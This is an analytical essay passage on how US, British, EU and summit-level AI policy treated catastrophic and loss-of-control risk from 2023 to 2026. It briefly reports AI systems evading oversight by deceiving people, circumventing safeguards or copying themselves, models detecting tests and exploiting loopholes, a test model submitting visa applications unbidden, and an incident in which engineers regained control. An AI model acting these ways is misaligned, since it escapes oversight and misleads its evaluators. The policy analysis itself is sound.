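The order gave the government information but no power to stop a model, even if it did badly in the tests. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (October 2024) reported that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks under the order on schedule. That is good evidence of effort, though many of the tasks had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reporting but had not completed it when Biden left office.

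### The repeal and a new vocabulary

Donald Trump ran in 2024 on a party platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that Executive Order 14148 revoked it, although people often credit Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. Nobody in the new administration could have studied the companies' reports by the afternoon of the inauguration, so the repeal is evidence that the people in charge had changed, not that any official had reassessed the risk and found it smaller.

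Executive Order 14179 made "global AI dominance" the aim of the policy that would replace Biden's, and called for an action plan. It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Vice President JD Vance gave a similar message at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and in 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation carried out "under the guise of national security". The center still tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, and it gained the job of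 assessing foreign AI systems. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center was by then testing models from more companies than the institute had under Biden.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", is mostly about building data centres, removing rules, exporting American AI and keeping advanced chips from China. It doesn't discuss extinction, but it accepts that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It recommends research on interpreting and controlling them, as well as government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The plan justifies this research on the grounds that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour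 they can't predict. Researchers worried about loss of control want much the same work done, so it could also help with that danger, which the plan doesn't mention.

The December 2025 order was aimed at state AI laws, which some states had begun to pass while Congress had not regulated AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and called for a national law that would override many state rules. The order itself struck down no state laws, because a president can't do that. It still mattered for existential risk because the closest thing to a binding American rule on the subject was a California law passed in September 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including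 the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic models

In spring 2026 the administration prepared an order on frontier models. Company executives were due to attend a signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off because he disliked parts of the text. Newsday reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony.

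*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is mainly about defending computers against attack. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, called this a "notable evolution" in the administration's stance. It was a notable change from 2025, but the order called for much less than Biden's.

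| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How it picks out models | Dangerous abilities; at first, computing power used in training | Hacking ability, by a classified test |
| Dangers it names | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What companies must do | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing; they may offer early access |
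| Power to stop a release | None | None, and it authorises no mandatory licensing |

The newer order is stronger in one respect because it lets officials use a model themselves, and they learn more that way than by reading a company's account of its own tests. But the 30-day period comes before release to outside partners and does not limit internal use, so the framework does little about recursive self-improvement.

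Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the White House's AI framework works. In September, advocates of AI regulation complained in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

Also in June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, as Scribner (2026) recounted in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. This was a heavier intervention for Anthropic than anything in either order, and it shows that the government could act against a model without a licensing law. However, other developers can infer little from the decision about what would get their own models blocked, and it doesn't oblige officials to act the next time.

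### From "hoax" to auditors

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said he was worried that the United States might not win at AI, and estimated that it was about a year ahead of China.

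On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared, Trump used social media to call the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026), and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). In these posts he questioned the motives of the people who were worried, but did not argue that AI systems would remain under control.

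Fifteen days later Trump signed a safety agreement with some of those people. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what companies that train and deploy frontier models should have under the accord:

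- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

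Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The accord allows that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

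The accord does not strictly contradict the "hoax" posts, since a person can want companies to prevent break-ins while thinking that extinction is a fantasy. But the president had signed a document that asks companies to monitor whether their models are aligned, and misalignment is the problem that the people he called hoaxers were warning about. On the same day, according to Basu, news broke that Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

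Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage the term now covers any AI, including spam filters, whereas in the research literature and the bills before Congress it means something that doesn't exist yet. The phrase's appearance in a federal document from after September 2026 therefore doesn't imply that the government expects machines to surpass people.

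On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI policy. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to lead it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI's risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It also told companies to report incidents promptly and began work on an early-warning system for such incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the first case it dealt with was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and members did not discuss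 any new laws or rules at the meeting.

Trump's tone was milder in November. In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards and said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). By calling the risks manageable, he acknowledged that they exist, which was a real change from September, though he didn't specify which guardrails he meant or mention extinction. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations …* (2026). Someone who holds both views would favour arrangements like the accord.

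On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. By the end of the month, each was to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027, and each company would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

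These are the first dates set for any of the accord's promises, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet them. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and the companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are the companies' own, whereas financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write.

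### Congress

Congress held public hearings on the risks of AI in 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei mainly warned that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, while Bengio and Russell also discussed losing control of systems more capable than people.

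In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body. It never became law. Two years later they introduced a bill to have the government test advanced AI for dangers that included loss of control. In 2023 Blumenthal had interpreted a sentence about human extinction as a reference to employment, so his support for the bill is one of the clearer cases of a legislator coming to treat the risk as a subject in its own right. The two senators' bill doesn't show that the Senate as a whole changed its view.

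By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward several much more detailed proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three in the table, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI …* (2026) criticises the fourth.

| Proposal | Who backs it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
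| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Its backers include one Republican | Put government evaluators inside companies; make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions; allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, independent, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pause advanced AI development; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

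The first three bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which puts them in conflict with the administration's December 2025 order. They differ in how much they would require of a company before anyone has found its models dangerous. Schiff's bill would make every developer of an advanced model wait for approval, whereas Trahan's would require the regulator to find a reason to intervene.

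Only two of the four would directly address the speed of development. The SAFE AI Act is a pacing measure, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, too late for the attack by AI agents that Amodei thought possible within 6 to 12 months. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose a full pause, and its "precursor" clause extends the pause to systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's headline, the bill would cover AI that already exists. Supporters could reply that a ban would be useless if it took effect only after superintelligence had arrived. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

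The number of bills is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believes, because any member can introduce one. Scribner listed other bills under consideration in September, including a Stop Rogue AI Act. The number of members from both parties who sign on is a better measure, and only one Republican had signed on to the SAFE AI Act draft. Bills that haven't passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. A bill that passes still needs the signature of a president who opposes "robust regulation", or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

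### Why the government's position moved

The change of party in January 2025 explains the largest legal change in these four years, the end of companies' duty to report. Party can't explain the policy changes in 2026, because a single administration cancelled an order, signed a weaker one, forced two models offline, called the danger a hoax and then set deadlines for safety audits. Party also matters less than it seems for government testing, since both administrations had testers check whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Biden administration went further mainly by naming evasion of human control as a risk and by requiring companies to report.

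Incidents better explain what the government asked of companies in the autumn. Mascellino connects the accord's language about models that hack to recent disclosures by three of its signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The 2023 commitments, which came before any such incident, had nothing as specific. The task force's interest in early warnings also fits this explanation. But most of those disclosures came before Trump's posts of 14 September. They seem to have convinced the administration that AI agents can hack, but not to have convinced the president that agents could do anything worse.

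Company lobbying most clearly affected the June order. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the result as "the AI industry's latest victory". By the autumn, though, the heads of several leading companies were asking for more regulation than the White House would accept, so their lobbying can't be why it refused. Huang and Sacks, who both opposed Amodei's proposals, were closer to the president's position. Companies may ask for less regulation in private than in public, which a comparison of published statements would not show.

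Public opinion favours caution. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults also said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. This may have encouraged Trump's milder tone, but there is little sign that it caused the change. He made his remark about guardrails just after the midterm elections of 3 November, too late to win his party any votes. Only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats, so his own supporters were putting less pressure on him than the public as a whole was.

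Competition with China was the reason Trump gave most often. He cited it when he cancelled the May signing, when he denied any concern about extinction and when he said he didn't mind guardrails. Biden's order had also stated that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", but it still required companies to report. Because the competition was constant, it can't explain why policy changed from one month to the next, but it helps explain why so little of the change became law. Trump accepted the accord, which delays the companies little, and objected to measures that he thought would slow them down. He also raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. An agreement that slowed both countries would address his stated objection, while more evidence of danger would not.

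## Britain, the European Union and the international summits

Britain opened the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park two days after President Joe Biden signed his 2023 order on AI. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". After the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". All the countries from the Bletchley agreement except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it.

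Some governments were still worried about the worst outcomes. In the same period the EU brought loss of control within the scope of a binding law, and by the end of 2026 a British prime minister was warning members of Parliament about that risk.

### The four declarations

| Summit | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | What states promised | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Names both | To study the risks together, develop risk-based policies at home and meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
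| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Describes loss of control in detail; calls the risks "severe" | To identify thresholds of severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Names neither | To launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network studying AI's effect on jobs | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; not the United States or Britain |
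| New Delhi, February 2026 | Names neither | Nothing binding; endorsers "take note" of voluntary projects | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain and China |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) traces the danger to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It adds that developers don't fully understand what their models can do. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they did not mention extinction. A government could sign this text whether it worried only about terrorists using AI or about AI escaping its operators. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the declaration a landmark that recognised "a shared consensus". The signatories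 agreed that catastrophe is possible but gave no view on how likely or near it was, and they asked companies only for openness about their plans to manage the risks.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group at Bletchley, made up of ten countries and the EU but not China, backed working with AI developers to test their models. The developers there included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

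Six months later, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The next day, a larger group of ministers agreed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which has the most exact description of loss of control in any of the summit documents. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. Capability and propensity are different problems, because a model might be able to deceive its operators but never try, or might try and fail.

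The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies went further in separate voluntary commitments, promising to publish their own thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below them. This amounts to a conditional pause, although each company would decide for itself when it had met the condition.

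### Paris

The Paris declaration set no thresholds. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how France changed the size and subject of the meeting. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, most with advanced AI industries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity, and by the end he had announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI.

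The declaration is mainly about giving more countries access to AI, protecting jobs and limiting AI's energy use. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists "safe" among other desirable qualities and praises the earlier summits, so Caroli slightly overstated the change in concluding that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. But no country promised to act on severe risks. Some of the roughly 100 side events still dealt with the risks of frontier AI, especially loss of control, and according to Caroli many of the companies had kept their promise from Seoul to publish safety frameworks. None of them presented its framework on the main stage.

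Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign its declaration. Others approved of the summit's change in focus, including the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, he called it "a welcome shift" from talk of existential threats to shared concerns such as human rights and the future of work. His view is close to that of the researchers who answered the 2023 pause letter by pointing to harms AI was already causing.

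US Vice President JD Vance also wanted to move the discussion away from safety, but for other reasons. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity". He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He wanted a system of international rules that helps people create AI "rather than strangles it", and criticised EU laws on online content and data protection. He also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

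In the passages on regulation, Vance argued about its costs. People could agree or disagree with him on that whether or not they thought a superintelligent system might escape human control. His speech is therefore good evidence of what the new administration wanted from other governments, but weak evidence of what it believed about the risk.

### Two refusals

The United States and Britain both declined to sign in Paris, apparently for opposite reasons.

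The US government gave no official explanation, according to the Law Gazette. The reported objections had little to do with catastrophic risk. Caroli reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government said it agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the government's explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords.

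Many people doubted the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. Tasioulas suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States, which Downing Street denied. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* called that explanation "undeniably convenient" and looked for causes in domestic policy, where the government had come to treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. A trade body for British AI companies welcomed the refusal as a sign that ministers would be pragmatic and keep working with American partners.

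A year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which makes its stated reason for refusing in Paris harder to accept in full. The text agreed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains even less on global governance and national security. On security, it notes that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important and recognises the value of voluntary measures led by industry. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. If the weakness of the Paris text had been Britain's only objection, it should have refused this one too, but by then the United States was also signing.

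The two decisions are more consistent for the United States. The New Delhi text includes respect for national sovereignty, treats energy use as a question of efficiency and creates no new authority. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organisations had joined. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala a few days later, and the final list has 92 names.

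The number of signatories tripled as the declarations' discussion of severe risk dwindled to nothing. A host that invites a hundred governments needs wording they will all accept, and many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about controlling the frontier. The host also chooses the subject, and Britain named its meeting after safety, France after action and India after impact. The 26 countries that signed at both Bletchley and New Delhi never withdrew what they had agreed in 2023. The omission shows that signatories no longer needed to mention the danger to reach agreement and that nobody insisted on it, but not that they think the danger is unreal. Researchers who don't mention extinction in an open-ended survey answer may likewise still take it seriously.

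### Britain's institute and its new name

In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who called it, quoted the May 2023 statement on extinction and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said that Britain would not rush to regulate, since a government can't write sensible laws for something it doesn't yet understand. To gain that understanding, his government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was the first publicly backed institute of its kind in the world, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. It grew out of a government task force that had already recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. It can test models only with the developers' cooperation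 and has no power to block a release.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By then Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team, working with the Home Office, to research criminal uses of AI such as committing fraud and creating images of child sexual abuse. It promised closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

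Some of these changes were smaller than they sounded. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his department already handled bias. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" is hard to reconcile with the new criminal misuse team, but it was true of most of what the institute did.

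At first it was less clear whether the institute would keep studying loss of control. Every danger listed in the February announcement involved people misusing AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Birtwistle's complaint that the government "appears to be pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, that their full extent was unknown, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

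The institute's later work is better evidence than either text. In April 2025 it published a set of tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers, one of the abilities that ministers had named in Seoul. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. In November 2026 it was still assessing methods for keeping powerful systems safe. It concluded that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The word "security" gave the institute a more popular justification and a new line of work on crime, but it didn't end research on loss of control.

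British policy moved least on legislation. Before the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By early 2025 the bill had been delayed indefinitely, according to an analysis from Queen Mary University of London, which links the delay to the refusal to sign in Paris. In July 2025 Twycross still called AI legislation a clear "ambition" while promising to minimise burdens on business. The institute's access to models therefore still depended on companies' goodwill, much as its American counterpart's did.

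### British ministers in late 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, British ministers had to respond to warnings of extinction. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, at first called for countries to build defences. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 28 September that he wanted Britain to take a lead in addressing the threats. Three days later, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported that he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

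By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded much more alarmed. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarised his proposal that nations should urgently agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He hoped for a deal in 2027 among the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Two days later, Narayan suggested that he too was worried about human extinction, according to *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

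Narayan's two statements, made nine weeks apart, don't contradict each other. Like some of the experts in Severin Field's survey, he may worry about the danger and also think that others exaggerate it. Still, he told the public quite different things when he complained about doomerism and when he expressed concern about extinction. The prime minister had spoken between the two statements, and ministers usually follow the prime minister's position.

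Sunak and Burnham both accepted that people could lose control of AI, so Britain's official view that this is possible stayed the same across a change of party. Sunak placed the danger at the far end of a range of unlikely cases, while Burnham presented its starting point, AI that improves itself, as something that could arrive soon. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei described the same kind of shift in their own views. Burnham had more information than Sunak did. He told MPs that someone had warned him AI could advance beyond human control, and he had his own institute's assessment that safety methods might fail. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. That attack was a case of misuse, so it supports the general claim that AI is dangerous more than the claim that people could lose control of it.

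His request was modest compared with the warning. Very few people would argue that humans should lose control of AI, so most governments could accept the principle without changing anything. The principle would matter if the G20 also agreed on what a developer must demonstrate before training or using a system, and on who checks. Ministers in Seoul set out to answer a similar question about thresholds in 2024, but had no results to present in Paris.

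### The European Union's law

In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read out the statement on extinction risk from AI published that May. She called for a global body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The original draft had no rules for general-purpose models like GPT-4. Legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT.

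The Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which means that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and about half of what GPT-4 probably took, so the European rules covered models that already existed.

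Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models from theft. The definition of systemic risk mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. An explanatory passage near the start of the law does mention control, referring to international work that had identified "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase comes from the text 28 countries agreed at Bletchley in November 2023, and it is one of the few that can be traced from a voluntary summit text into legislation. The passage adds the danger of models that copy themselves or train other models. It guides how officials and courts read the law but creates no duty by itself.

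The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turned the general duty into steps. It names four systemic risks that a developer must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

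For each risk, a developer that signs the code sets levels of risk in advance, estimates which level its model has reached and decides whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way that it is complying. Most of the leading American developers signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

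The EU law goes further than any American federal rule, since Biden's order only made companies report, but it has two large gaps. First, developers choose their own definitions of acceptable risk, though they have to justify them to the Commission. Second, the law generally applies only to models that a company places on the European market. Before offering a new model in Europe, a developer in California could spend months using it to build the next one. Amodei and others see the danger of recursive self-improvement in that internal use.

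European leaders meanwhile became less confident about regulating AI. In Paris, seventeen months after quoting the extinction statement, von der Leyen spoke mostly about competition. According to Caroli, she said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced a further €50 billion of public money, which would bring planned public and private investment to €200 billion. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that Europe appeared to be reconsidering its strict approach. That November the Commission proposed postponing large parts of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in recruitment or medical devices, would take effect in December 2027 or later instead of August 2026.

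The proposal, which people sometimes cite as Europe's retreat from AI safety, would reduce protection from many everyday harms, but it didn't change the duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties had begun in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers who ignore them was due to start a year later. The EU's legal position on loss of control therefore didn't weaken when its leaders changed their tone.

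In September 2026, in the week of Coxon's resignation, the European Commission called for global rules on AI, as Constantin reported. The call came shortly before a meeting between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The timing suggests a practical motive alongside any new fear, because the EU's own rules can't do much about a race between the United States and China.

### The International AI Safety Report

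The governments at Bletchley wanted a common account of the evidence, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. The report doesn't recommend policies. About a hundred experts contribute to each edition. A writing team drafts the chapters from published research, and outside reviewers and an advisory panel comment on them. The panel's members come from some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio and the writers make the final decisions on the content, and staff from the British institute run the process.

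Bengio is one of the best-known people warning about AI, which could make readers suspect the result. But the advisers on the first edition included Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have both criticised the emphasis on extinction, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

In the 2026 edition, the experts agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, although those systems were getting better at relevant tasks such as working for long periods without help. They also agreed that it had become more common for models to recognise when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. Some experts think loss of control is implausible in the future, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but so serious that it deserves attention.

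The agreement about current systems predates the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Engineers regained control in that case, so it wasn't a full loss of control, but a panel meeting today might word the reassurance more carefully.

### How far it resembles climate science

Von der Leyen had asked for something like the IPCC, and the AI report resembles it in some respects. Both assess other people's research instead of doing their own, draw experts from many countries, and leave policy choices to governments.

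The main difference in procedure is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the AI report. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments go through the summary of each climate report line by line, and it appears only when they all accept it. This is slow, and critics say it produces cautious wording, but a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. Without this step, the AI report can come out every year, which suits a field where evidence goes out of date within months, but ministers can also praise it and ignore it. Most of the countries that named people to the advisory panel went on to sign declarations in Paris and New Delhi that don't mention the report's most serious subject.

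A new UN body might eventually fill that gap. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Unlike Bengio's report, the panel belongs to nearly all the world's governments, but it has no equivalent of line-by-line approval.

The IPCC's reports and Bengio's International AI Safety Report differ more in their evidence than in their procedure. Climate scientists can check their physical models against more than a century of temperature measurements. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and the IPCC no longer gives a probability for its central finding, that people have warmed the planet, but calls it unequivocal. Nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control of AI, and much of the relevant research consists of recent experiments on models that companies soon replace. A single probability for loss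 of control would hide the disagreement that Bengio's writers were asked to describe.

The report's experts were right not to try to create agreement, because a consensus process can only record agreement that already exists. The surveys and the persuasion tournaments found the same wide spread of views among people who had never met as a panel. Von der Leyen's comparison with the IPCC therefore works as a plan for an institution, but it misleads when politicians use it to suggest that scientists agree about extinction from AI as they agree about warming. The report's experts share a much weaker judgement, that nobody can yet rule out losing control of future systems and that current tests may not give enough warning.

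## China's official position and its talks with the United States

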